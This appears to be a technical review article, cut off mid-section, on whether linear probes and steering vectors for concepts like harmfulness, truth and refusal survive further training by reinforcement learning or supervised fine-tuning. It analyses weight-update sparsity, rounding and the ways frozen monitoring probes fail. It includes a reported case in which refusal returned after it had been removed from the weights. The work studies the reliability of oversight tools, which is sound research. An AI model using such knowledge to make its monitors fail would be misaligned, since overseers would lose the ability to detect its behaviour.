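# Probes and steering vectors after reinforcement learning and after supervised fine-tuning

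## What are probes and steering vectors, and what does it mean for one to survive training?

A large language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of several thousand numbers for every token, called the token's activation at that layer. Many concepts, such as harmfulness or truth, correspond at least roughly to a direction in the space of activations, so examples with the concept lie further along that direction than examples without it. A linear probe measures how far an activation lies along such a direction to detect the concept. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the activations while the model runs to change what it writes.

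A probe needs only a few hundred labelled examples and one matrix multiplication per input, according to *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026). But when the developer trains the model further, its weights change, and so do its activations for the same text. Anyone who monitors or steers the model must then either repeat the labelling and fitting or trust the old tool. The old tool was built for the starting model, the saved version from which further training began.

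Further training takes two broad forms. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Either can produce a "thinking" model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers.

### Activations, probes and steering vectors

Most work on probes uses activations from the residual stream, a running sum that every layer adds to. At a given layer, it is the token's input embedding (the vector that represents the token as it enters the network) plus the outputs of all the attention and feed-forward blocks so far. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, it is a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token.

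Write h for one such activation. A linear probe has a weight vector w and an offset b, and its score is

w·h + b

A score above the threshold, normally 0, counts as a detection. Logistic regression, a common fitting method, picks w and b so that the score predicts the labels of a training set. A score of 0 then corresponds to an estimated probability of one half. The score depends only on the component of h along w, so moving h any distance at right angles to w doesn't change it.

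Accuracy is the share of correct decisions at the threshold. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random example with the concept scores above a random example without it. A perfect ranking gives 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the AUROC, because it depends only on the ranking, but it can sharply reduce accuracy.

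The simplest concept direction is the difference of means, which is the mean activation over examples with the concept minus the mean over examples without it. It doesn't account for how widely the examples spread within each class. Logistic regression also uses that spread, as does the Fisher discriminant, which divides out the within-class covariance. Both give a direction that tilts away from the line between the two means if that separates the classes more cleanly.

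Steering replaces h with h + αv, where v is the steering vector and α sets the strength. A negative α suppresses the concept. A related operation removes the component of h along v, and this can be made permanent by editing the weights.

A probe and a steering vector are both directions in the same space, but the best direction for detecting a concept is not always the best for steering it. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) distinguishes a direction that divides the space into two regions from one along which an activation must move before the model treats the concept as having its opposite value. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested a continuous family of directions, from a discriminant to the difference of means, in three instruction-tuned models. They compared steering effects at strengths that disturbed the model's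 predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount. The best detectors reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. For truthfulness, however, the best detector shifted the model's answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference of means did. For sentiment, it steered about as well, so the gap depends on the concept.

### What each training method optimises

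Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains on pairs of a prompt x and a target answer y. The loss is the negative log-probability of the answer, summed over its tokens: −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎). Every target token contributes to the weight update, including tokens the model would almost never have chosen itself. The loss has no term that keeps the model close to its starting point. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (Elcock, Shen and colleagues, 2026) also studies a variant that adds a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from the starting model's.

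For reasoning models, distillation means SFT on reasoning traces that a stronger model wrote. The distilled DeepSeek-R1 models are the standard example. DeepSeek fine-tuned existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples curated with its large reasoning model R1, without a reinforcement-learning stage. The resulting models write long chains of thought as R1 does, but in a comparison of training methods they belong with SFT.

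In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict their preferences. The language model then writes its own answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the language model's weights to raise the scores. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, ran this procedure for about 420 steps on a public dataset of prompts and answers. They used only the prompts from the dataset and trained on on-policy answers, meaning answers sampled from the model being trained.

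Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. It trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, using the starting model as the reference point. Developers often run DPO between SFT and reinforcement learning. *WildTrace* (2026), a benchmark for detecting training data, used 2.15 million SFT samples, 260,000 DPO preference pairs and 170,000 reinforcement learning samples for the open model OLMo-3 7B.

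Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces human judgement with an automatic check. The check determines whether the final answer to a mathematical problem is right, or what share of the tests a program passes. Most of the relevant studies use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). For each prompt, the model samples a group of answers. The checker gives each answer a reward R, which GRPO converts into an advantage, (R − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

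In Elcock and colleagues' mathematics runs, each group had sixteen answers, and each answer received a reward of 1 or 0. If four of the sixteen are right, the mean reward μ is 0.25 and the standard deviation σ is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all sixteen are right, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the group contributes no reward signal. A clipping rule limits the incentive to change an answer's probability far in one update, and a small KL penalty discourages the model from moving far from its starting point.

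SFT trains the model to predict every token of a target answer, usually one it didn't write. In GRPO, the model generates its own answers, which were therefore already likely enough for it to produce, and each whole answer gets a single score.

### Four tests of survival

"The probe still works" can mean several things, and studies of further training use at least four tests.

A frozen probe is fitted on the starting model and applied, with its weights and offset unchanged, to the trained model's activations. Its accuracy or AUROC there is the most direct test of survival, because an auditor reusing an old detector would apply it in the same way. A refitted probe is trained from scratch on new labels and new activations from the trained model. If it performs well, a linear classifier can still decode the concept, but that is no evidence that the old probe works. The angle between the old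 and new concept directions, usually reported as its cosine, measures how far the direction has turned. The steering effect is the change in behaviour when the old vector is added to the trained model's activations. None of these four measures tracks changes in the weights directly, and a probe or vector could fail any of them even after an update with high update sparsity, meaning that most weights stay unchanged.

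A tool can pass one test of survival and fail another. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) trained a model with GRPO on coding problems and probed it for which item in the prompt belonged with which name. Accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714 for the frozen probe, which was kept unchanged from before training, and to 0.792 for a probe refitted afterward. Refitting therefore recovered about half of the loss, although Ravulapalli and Chadha caution that this comparison can't distinguish a rotated direction from lost information. Refitted probes can also improve. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), probes for truth had lower error on the post-trained versions of OLMo-3 than on the base model, at every number of training labels. A probe fitted to the base model could still be useless on the post-trained versions despite this gain.

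A probe can also stay accurate when the direction it relies on rotates. Tsatsos fitted probes for unsafe requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a distilled reasoning model and an instruction-tuned chat model. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had turned by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUROC on the main test set changed by −0.011 to +0.027.

Steering needs its own test because it depends on how later layers use a direction as well as on whether the direction is present. Glass and colleagues removed the refusal direction from the weights of five models, which cut the average rate of refusing harmful requests from 0.90 to 0.06. After SFT on general instruction data, of which roughly 0.1% were refusals, the rate rose to 0.61. Further training reversed only about 0.4% of the edit on average across all their runs, so the models had evidently recovered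 the behaviour in some other way. Checking only the edited direction would not have revealed that refusals had returned.

### Why two probes with a low cosine can still agree

The cosine between two weight vectors treats every dimension of the activation space equally, although a probe's scores depend only on the dimensions in which the data vary.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. Across the examples, the first has a standard deviation of 10 and the second, which is independent of the first, has a standard deviation of 0.1. One probe has the weights (1, 0) and another has the weights (1, 2). The angle between them is large, about 63° (a cosine of 0.45), but they rank nearly all examples alike because the second coordinate adds only about 0.2 to scores that spread over tens of units.

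The Mahalanobis cosine corrects for this by weighting each dimension by the covariance of the data. In the two-coordinate example it is 0.9998. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, tested how well both measures predict whether a probe fitted on one dataset works on another. For truthfulness in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the Mahalanobis cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC and the plain cosine for 44%. On a set of general language tasks, the plain cosine accounted for only 6%. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), the plain cosine was near zero for most pairs of truth-related domains, but a probe fitted on truths by definition still reached an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts. These experiments changed the dataset and kept the model fixed, so they support using the Mahalanobis cosine across versions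 of a model only by analogy. It also worked less well for difference-of-means directions.

Noise in the fitting lowers the cosine further. A fit can have many nearly equivalent solutions, so two probes can differ even when the concept hasn't changed. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), which examined small puzzle-solving networks rather than language models, found a cosine of only about 0.71 between probes for the same Sudoku property across random seeds. The cosine also depends on which kind of direction is compared. For the same distilled models, Tsatsos found cosines of 0.82 to 0.86 between old and new differences of means, but 0.67 to 0.77 between the weight vectors of old and new probes. A reported cosine can count as evidence of change only when it is compared with a baseline from two fits on the same model.

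### Shift, rotation and compression

Training can move a pair of classes in three simple ways, and each harms a frozen probe differently. Suppose examples without the concept sit at −1 along w and examples with it sit at +1, so the gap between the classes is 2, and the threshold is at 0.

A shift moves both classes together. If training moves them by 1.5 along w, they end up at 0.5 and 2.5. Both are above the threshold, so the probe flags every example, although the ranking of the examples is unchanged.

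In a rotation, the line from one class to the other turns away from w, and the frozen probe measures only the old gap times the cosine of the angle. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.72 between the probe directions of the base and post-trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. A rotation of that size would shrink the gap along w from 2 to 1.44.

In a compression, the direction stays the same and the classes move closer together. Elcock and colleagues measure this as the distance between the class means after training, divided by the distance before. One of their ratios for refusal is 0.87, from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model after SFT on mathematics with a weak KL penalty. At that ratio, a gap of 2 would shrink to 1.74.

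In real data, examples within a class vary. If each class is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and training doesn't change that spread, the AUROC is Φ(gap/√2), where the gap is the distance between the class means and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Change | Class centres along w | Gap | AUROC, frozen probe | AUROC, refitted probe | False alarms, frozen probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
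| None | −1 and +1 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 16% |
| Shift of 1.5 | +0.5 and +2.5 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 69% |
| Rotation to cosine 0.72 | −0.72 and +0.72 | 1.44 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 24% |
| Compression to 0.87 | −0.87 and +0.87 | 1.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 19% |

A new threshold corrects the shift, and refitting the probe after a rotation recovers the whole gap. Refitting does not help with compression, because the classes themselves are harder to tell apart. These changes can also combine. For example, rotation to 0.72 together with compression to 0.87 would leave a gap of 1.25.

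Real models can deviate from this arithmetic in either direction. If the scatter within each class shrinks in proportion to the gap between the class means, compression doesn't lower the AUROC, but the scatter can't be determined from a ratio of class-mean distances. Rotation can also reduce class separation by less than its cosine implies. For the four distilled models, the angles Tsatsos measured predicted that a frozen probe would keep 82% to 86% of the class separation available to a refitted one. The frozen probes kept 88% to 98%, with wide margins of error. Part of the rotation may have been in directions orthogonal to the probe's weights, where it cannot affect the score.

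A steering vector can fail in a fourth way if the direction is still present but the model produces the behaviour through other parts of the network, as in the refusal experiment of Glass and colleagues. The fifth kind of failure comes from a change in the text, and it can happen even when the model is the same. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in one test set, but on the same base models it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another. This problem also arises with thinking models, because a probe fitted on short prompts may have to work on a long chain of thought.

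A probe that "degraded after training" could have failed in any of these ways. To compare reinforcement learning with SFT, we need to know which of these failures each method causes, and how strongly.

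## How do supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change the weights?

Further training can change the activations for a given text only by changing the model's weights. Many developers publish a model's weights from before and after a stage of training, so researchers can subtract one set from the other and study the difference, called the update. SFT changes nearly all of the weights, while reinforcement learning often leaves more than half of them unchanged. The two methods also affect the structure of each weight matrix differently. The reasons are less settled, but one may be that reinforcement learning usually uses a lower learning rate (which sets the size of each training step), and the format that stores the weights rounds small changes away.

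### How many weights change

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared the weights of published models before and after training. They counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 10⁻⁵. SFT left 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96.0% unchanged across ten models and seven algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and DPO. In one of the ten, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86% of the weights were unchanged after about 8,000 steps of GRPO applied directly to a base model, without SFT. The paper summarizes the result as a change to 5% to 30% of the weights, but its appendix includes a Mistral model, trained with a preference method called ORPO, in which 47% changed.

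The changed weights were spread across the layers in similar proportions for nearly every weight matrix, and only the small layer-normalisation weights hardly changed. The rank of an update is the number of independent directions in which it can change a matrix's output. In the four models that Mukherjee and colleagues examined, the updates had 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum rank. An update can therefore be sparse without being low-rank. For example, changing 20% of the entries in a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns changes 3.4 million entries, which is enough to affect the output in every direction.

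Separate runs tended to change the same weights. A second DPO run with a different random seed changed 60.5% of the weights that the first had changed, compared with 36.7% expected by chance. Mukherjee and colleagues also compared a DPO run with a run of PRIME, a reinforcement learning algorithm that also rewards intermediate reasoning steps. The two runs used different data and seeds, but the PRIME run changed 59.1% of the weights that the DPO run changed, compared with 23.0% expected by chance.

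They then repeated a DPO run and a PRIME run, training only the weights that had changed the first time. In each repeat, every weight ended within 10⁻⁴ of its value in the original run, and the model scored at least as well on average. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the PRIME model from the repeat scored 72.2%, compared with 69.8% for the original.

One proposed explanation for how many weights change is the training data. A model needs little adjustment when it trains on answers it was already likely to write, and more when it trains on someone else's. Exceptions to the usual difference between the methods support this. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in which the model writes many answers and SFT trains on the good ones, left 91% of the weights unchanged in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. DPO on data unlike the model's own answers left only about 7% unchanged. A KL penalty made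 almost no difference, with 69.8% unchanged in a GRPO run that had one and 68.8% in a run without it.

These cases show that the label "SFT" or "reinforcement learning" doesn't determine how many weights change. They are weaker evidence that the data are the cause, because several of the models came from different developers with different training recipes, and Mukherjee and colleagues did not hold the learning rate constant across the models.

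### A count based on the stored values

With a fixed tolerance of 10⁻⁵, a weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002 counts as unchanged, as *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out. When Mukherjee and colleagues lowered the tolerance to 10⁻⁸, the share of weights counted as unchanged fell from 80.8% to 52.5% in a PPO model and from 96.0% to 71.8% in a model trained with another preference method, KTO. In a GRPO model it barely changed, from 68.5% to 68.1%.

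Zhu and colleagues instead counted a weight as unchanged only if its stored value was identical before and after. The models use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that is standard for language models. On this stricter count, SFT left 0.6% to 18.8% of the weights unchanged and reinforcement learning left 36% to 92%. Three of the model families allow a comparison within the family:

| Starting model | Further training | Weights unchanged |
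|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | SFT on R1's reasoning traces | 2.8% |
| The distilled 1.5B model | GRPO on mathematics | 53.8% |
| The distilled 1.5B model | GRPO on mixed tasks, long run | 38.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | SFT on mathematics and code | 0.6% |
| The resulting 8B model | GRPO on mathematics and code | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | SFT on mathematics | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | GRPO on mathematics | 68.3% |

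The 14-billion-parameter pair is the fairest comparison, because both runs began from the same model and reached similar performance in mathematics. The gap between them is about 50 percentage points. The unchanged share also seems to depend on how long training lasts. In the 1.5-billion-parameter family, two long runs on mixed tasks left 36% and 38% of the weights unchanged, compared with 46% to 54% for three runs on mathematics or code alone. However, in the PRIME run that Mukherjee and colleagues tracked, the share fell early and then levelled off at around 80%.

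### How rounding hides small changes

A bfloat16 number has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the binary digits after the leading 1. Seven bits allow 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next, so the gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the number.

A weight of 0.01 lies between 2⁻⁷ (about 0.0078) and 2⁻⁶ (about 0.0156), where neighbouring bfloat16 values are 2⁻¹⁴, or about 6.1 × 10⁻⁵, apart. A weight that starts on one of these values must move by more than half the gap, about 3.05 × 10⁻⁵, before it rounds to the next one. It therefore takes about 30 steps of 10⁻⁶ in the same direction, or about three steps of 10⁻⁵, to change the stored weight.

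Those step sizes correspond closely to learning rates. Nearly all language-model training uses the optimiser Adam or a variant of it, which divides a running average of each weight's gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's size. A typical step is therefore about as large as the learning rate, whether the gradients are large or small.

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured the effect during GRPO training of five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. At each step, about 99% of the bfloat16 weights stayed the same, even though about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient. The learning rate was 3 × 10⁻⁶, and the median weight in these models had a magnitude between 0.010 and 0.018, so the example of 0.01 is typical. With Adam's default settings, a single step cannot exceed ten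 times the learning rate, which here is 3 × 10⁻⁵, slightly too small to change a weight of 0.01. By Miahi and Belilovsky's rule of thumb, changing such a weight takes about 13 typical steps in one direction, though the exact bfloat16 spacing gives about 10.

Small steps can still add up, because the training software usually keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights and rounds it only for computation. After enough steps in one direction, the rounded value changes too. If the software stored only the rounded weights, each small step would be lost. When the developer publishes the model in bfloat16, any weight that has moved by less than half the gap between neighboring bfloat16 values rounds back to its old value.

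Rounding at each step doesn't by itself explain why so many weights are unchanged after a whole run. Four hundred steps of 3 × 10⁻⁶ in one direction would move a weight of 0.01 by 1.2 × 10⁻³, about 20 times the gap between adjacent representable values. If the weight ends where it began, its steps must have mostly cancelled.

A simple calculation shows how much the learning rate can matter. Suppose the weight takes 400 steps, each the size of the learning rate and equally likely to go up or down. Its net movement is typically about √400 = 20 steps. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, that is 2 × 10⁻⁵, less than half the gap between adjacent stored values, and the stored value has an 87% chance of ending where it began. The chance falls to 39% at 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 12% at 10⁻⁵. Real updates have trends as well as noise, so these figures don't predict the result for any particular model. But a tenfold difference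 in learning rate, with everything else equal, can change the share of weights that stay the same by as much as the difference between reinforcement learning and SFT.

### Changes to the structure of a weight matrix

Counting changed weights treats every weight as equally important. Another approach is to study how the update changes the matrix as a whole.

The singular value decomposition breaks a matrix into separate channels. Each channel has an input direction v, an output direction u and a strength σ, called the singular value. The input's component along v, multiplied by σ, becomes the output's component along u. The directions of the channels with the largest singular values span the principal subspace. The full list of singular values is the matrix's spectrum.

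Training can rotate the principal subspace, change the spectrum, or do both. Zhu and colleagues measured rotation by the angles between the old and new principal subspaces, and spectrum drift by the change in the singular values relative to their original size. In models of 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters, RLVR rotated the principal subspaces only slightly and left the spectrum almost identical, while SFT changed both much more. Models trained with reinforcement learning for web research, software engineering and other multi-step tasks resembled the RLVR models, as did two models trained on human preferences with DPO and a related method.

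From these results Zhu and colleagues argue that RLVR learns outside the principal subspace, in three steps:

1. Each on-policy update keeps the model's output probabilities close to their current values, which limits how far the weights can move.
2. The structure of the pretrained matrices directs this limited movement away from the principal directions, where a small change to the weights would have a large effect on the output.
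3. Rounding to bfloat16 then hides the smallest movements, so the update looks sparse.

The second step relies on a standard theorem that limits how far the principal subspace can rotate but doesn't determine the direction of the update. The sine of the rotation angle is at most the size of the update divided by the difference between the last singular value inside the subspace and the first one outside it. If that difference is 1, an update of size 0.1 can rotate the subspace by at most about 5.7°, and an update of size 0.01 by at most about 0.6°. A smaller update therefore has a lower limit on rotation whichever training method produced it, so comparing angles doesn't separate the update's direction from its size.

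Zhu and colleagues got direct evidence on direction by looking at which individual weights had changed. They rebuilt each matrix from only its strongest channels and labelled the largest entries of the result "principal weights". RLVR changed fewer of these than chance would predict, and more of the smallest weights. When they removed small weights from the principal group, its overlap with the changed weights fell further.

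Rounding would produce the same pattern. A weight of 0.1 has to move eight times as far as a weight of 0.01 before its stored value changes, so an update of equal size everywhere would appear to avoid large weights. Removing the small weights from the principal group would make this apparent avoidance stronger. Zhu and colleagues argue that precision alone can't be the cause because their training software accumulates gradients in 32 bits. This addresses the loss of small steps during training, but their count of changed weights still depends on rounded values.

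They also rotated or reordered the coordinates inside the attention blocks of two layers in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, without changing the model's outputs. Normally, two RLVR runs from the same model change many of the same weights. In the two altered layers, the overlap with an ordinary run fell to the level expected by chance, while it stayed high in the other layers. The pattern of changes therefore depends on the pretrained weights. But the alteration also moved the large and small weights to new positions, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the matrix's structure from the effect of rounding.

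### Evidence that complicates the off-principal account

Reinforcement learning can still work when only the principal weights are trainable, but it is slower and less effective. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues trained the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model with different halves of its weights frozen. After 320 steps, the model with only its principal weights trainable averaged 53.8% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.4% for the model with only the other half trainable and 57.4% for the unrestricted model. By 500 steps, the averages had risen to 55.4%, 56.9% and 58.6%, respectively.

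They also tested adapters, which are small added matrices that take the place of a full update. PiSSA, an adapter that starts from the principal directions, did no better than LoRA, the standard type, and often collapsed early at higher learning rates. The risk of updating the principal directions may therefore depend on step size.

A more serious complication comes from *ISO* (Zhu, Cong and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by a group that includes Sagnik Mukherjee and Hanqing Zhu, the first author of *The Path Not Taken*. *ISO* found that changes to the singular values accounted for about 2% of the update's length in RLVR and about 32% in the SFT stage before it.

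An update in a random direction would give a figure similar to the 2%, so the 2% is weak evidence that RLVR protects the spectrum. A 1,600 × 1,600 matrix has 2.56 million entries but only 1,600 singular values. On average, a small random update puts 1/1,600 of its squared length into changing the singular values, which corresponds to 2.5% of its length.

Zhu, Cong and colleagues formalized this comparison with a ratio that equals 1 for a random direction. Across matrix types, the ratio averaged 1.02 to 1.35 for RLVR and 89 to 1,364 for SFT. They conclude that RLVR has no strong tendency to avoid changing the singular values. RLVR changes them about as much as a random update of the same size would, while SFT changes them far more.

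This result covers only the singular values, so the earlier account's claim about the rotation of the principal subspace remains untested. But it removes one of the main pieces of evidence for that account, because a nearly constant spectrum no longer implies that something steers the update away from the principal directions. Random noise would also give a ratio near 1 and an update of nearly full rank. Neither measure identifies the part of the update that produces the new behaviour.

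Restoring the original singular values after RLVR, while keeping the new input and output directions, preserved most of the improvement in reasoning. Zhu, Cong and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with its singular values fixed from the start. This model reached the final accuracy of ordinary training after 260 updates instead of 400 and finished 2.2 percentage points ahead. Training only the singular values gave limited gains. The gains from RLVR thus depend mainly on changes to the directions that the model's matrices read from and write to, even though the strongest of those directions turn only a little.

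### How much of the gap is a gap in learning rate?

At least some of the difference in how many weights appear to change is probably due to learning rate. Miahi and Belilovsky note that reinforcement learning typically uses smaller learning rates than SFT because large updates destabilise it. Their GRPO runs became unstable above about 5 × 10⁻⁶. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues used 10⁻⁶ for most of their training runs, and Mukherjee and colleagues used 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the DPO and PRIME runs in which they froze most of the weights. At rates this low, bfloat16 hides a good deal of weight change that would be visible at 10⁻⁵.

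None of these studies measures how much of the gap in sparsity between RL and SFT the learning rate explains. Mukherjee and colleagues changed both the data and the algorithm and attributed the gap to the data, but a difference in learning rate could also have contributed. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues report that the sparsity largely disappeared when they raised the learning rate in RLVR, but they give no figures and ran no SFT at a matching rate. They add that Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found most of the sparsity gone when they stored the weights in 32 bits. Miahi and Belilovsky varied the learning rate systematically and found that it was the main control on sparsity. But they studied only GRPO and mostly compared weights a few steps apart, so their results explain how sparsity arises but not why SFT has less of it.

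The difference in spectra in *ISO* is harder to attribute to the learning rate, because the ratio measures the direction of the update. Making the same update ten times larger would barely change the ratio, so step size alone can't move it from near 1 to between 89 and 1,364. But the two stages differed in more than their training method. The SFT stage taught a Qwen model to write long chains of thought in the style of R1, while RLVR started from a model that could already do this. SFT's larger change in behaviour may account for some of the difference.

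A direct test would train copies of one model with SFT and with GRPO, at the same learning rate and for the same number of steps, and compare the 32-bit weights. It would also include SFT on the model's own answers, to separate the effect of the data from that of the loss. Until someone runs this test, a high share of unchanged weights is best attributed to how developers usually practise reinforcement learning, with small steps and on-policy data. SFT done the same way might produce a similarly sparse update, as the rejection-sampling result of 91% suggests.

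## Does a sparse weight update leave concept directions in place?

Reinforcement learning often leaves more than half of a model's weights unchanged, but that doesn't show that concept directions stay in place. How far a probe's score moves depends on the size of the update and on how well it lines up with the probe and the model's activations. An update to 5% of the weights can move a score as much as an update to all of them, or far more. Measurements of activations give better reasons to expect stable directions after RLVR. They suggest that adding a constant vector to the activations can reproduce much of RLVR's benefit, and such a shift would disrupt a probe's threshold more than its direction.

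### How a change to one matrix moves a probe's score

Take one weight matrix W with input x and output Wx. Training changes the matrix to W + ΔW. For the same input, the output then moves by ΔW·x, and the score of a probe with weights w on that output moves by

wᵀΔW·x = Σ wᵢ ΔWᵢⱼ xⱼ

The sum has one term for each entry of the matrix, equal to the change in that entry times one entry of the probe and one entry of the input. A few large terms with the same sign can add up to more than a million small terms that cancel.

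Suppose W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and w and x are unit vectors whose entries all have magnitude 1/√1000, or about 0.032. Training changes 5% of the million weights, each by +ε or −ε at random. Each row then has about 50 changed weights, so each coordinate of the output moves by about √50 × 0.032ε, or 0.22ε. The whole activation moves by √1000 × 0.22ε, or about 7.1ε. The probe's score changes by the sum of 50,000 terms of size ε/1000 with random signs, which is about 0.22ε.

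Suppose instead that training changes all the weights at random, but with the same Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). Each weight moves by only 0.22ε. The activation again moves by 7.1ε and the score by 0.22ε.

If the 50,000 changes instead have signs that match w and x, every term in the sum is positive, and the score moves by 50,000 × ε/1000 = 50ε. This is 224 times as far, although the same number of weights changed by the same amount.

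| Update | Weights changed | Frobenius norm | Activation moves by | Score moves by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, random signs | 5% | 224ε | 7.1ε | 0.22ε |
| Dense, random signs | 100% | 224ε | 7.1ε | 0.22ε |
| Sparse, matched signs | 5% | 224ε | 50ε | 50ε |
| Dense, matched signs | 100% | 224ε | 224ε | 224ε |

The last two rows show the one protection that sparsity gives. If the update's norm is fixed and w and x are spread evenly over their coordinates, the largest possible effect is proportional to the square root of the share of weights changed. Changing 5% of the weights limits the effect to 22% of the maximum for a dense update, but changing 30% limits it only to 55%.

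To estimate ε, suppose every weight in W is +0.01 or −0.01 at random, which makes a typical score about 0.01. Moving a weight of that size to the next bfloat16 value changes it by about 6.1 × 10⁻⁵. If 5% of the weights each move by one step, the score changes by about 0.1% of its typical size when the signs are random and by about 31% when they match.

Real updates fall between random and matched. For one training token, the gradient of the loss with respect to W is g·xᵀ, where x is the input and g is the gradient with respect to the output. A plain gradient step therefore moves the output for a new input x′ along g, by an amount proportional to x·x′. This aligns the update with inputs like those in the training data and with output directions that affect the reward. A probe whose direction overlaps with g will move more than the random calculation predicts. The optimiser Adam rescales each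 weight's step, which distorts this pattern but doesn't make it random.

Zhu and colleagues compared five RLVR runs from the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model and found that the changed weights formed stripes rather than being scattered at random. The stripes followed the rows of the query, key and value matrices, and the columns of the matrix that writes the attention output to the residual stream. In the example above, stripes make no difference, because w and x are spread evenly. But if x lay entirely on one fully changed column, random changes of ±ε would move the activation by about 32ε instead of 7.1ε.

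### Shifts, gaps and many layers

The same formula shows how a frozen probe is likely to fail. Let m be the midpoint between the mean inputs of the two classes, and d the difference between them. The update shifts both classes along w by wᵀΔW·m and changes the gap between them by wᵀΔW·d. Activations for different texts usually share a large component, so m is often much longer than d. If m is ten times as long, a random update typically shifts the scores ten times as far as it changes the gap, so the probe would need a new threshold before it needed a new direction.

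Most probes read the residual stream, which depends on many matrices. To first order, the activation at the probe's layer moves by

Δh ≈ Σ Jₗ ΔWₗ xₗ

where the sum runs over the matrices before that point and Jₗ describes how a small change at the output of matrix l carries forward. Since every layer adds to the residual stream, an early change continues to the later layers, and those layers also respond to it. Attention brings in changes from earlier tokens as well.

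If 100 matrices each move the score by 0.22ε in independent directions, the total change is about 2.2ε, rising to 22ε if they all move it in the same direction. The contributions are unlikely to be fully independent, because the same training signal updates every layer. Changed weights also act on inputs that have already changed, which adds higher-order terms. A probe in an early layer is less affected because fewer changed matrices come before it.

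### What would make the inference sound

A small enough update would barely change the probe's score, because the score cannot move by more than ‖w‖·‖ΔW‖·‖x‖, where ‖ΔW‖ is the most that the update can stretch any vector of length 1. Zhu and colleagues derive a limit on the size of one reinforcement learning step from the KL divergence between the model's outputs before and after it. If that divergence is at most K, the weights move by at most about √(2K/μ), where μ is the sensitivity of the output to the weights in the least sensitive direction that the step uses. For K = 0.0001, the limit is 0.014 if μ is 1, but 1.4 if μ is 0.0001. So the weights can move a long way in directions that barely affect the output, and a probe may read the activations that those weights control. The limit also covers only one step, and a run has hundreds or thousands of steps.

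Another possibility is that training avoids the directions in which activations vary most. That would protect some probes more than others. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the first coordinate had a standard deviation of 10 and the second 0.1. Suppose training adds 0.3 to the second coordinate of every activation. The scores of a probe that reads only the first coordinate don't change, while every score of a probe that reads only the second shifts by three standard deviations. Fisher discriminants and logistic regression can both put much of their weight on low-variance directions. The probes that detect a concept best may therefore be affected more by training than a plain difference of means.

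The third possibility is that the model trains in the "lazy" regime, a term from the theory of neural networks. In this regime the weights stay so close to their starting values θ₀ that the output is almost linear in the change:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

The gradients on the right act as features of the input x, and they stay at their initial values. In very wide networks, where the theory is exact, internal representations hardly change during lazy training.

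### Is RLVR lazy?

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, tested this on published models. For each one, they computed the linear approximation around the starting model and measured the KL divergence from the trained model to that approximation. A value near zero means the approximation predicts the trained model's outputs well.

| Starting model | Further training | KL divergence |
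|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | SFT on R1's reasoning traces | 12.73 |
| The distilled 1.5B model | GRPO on mathematics | 0.06 |
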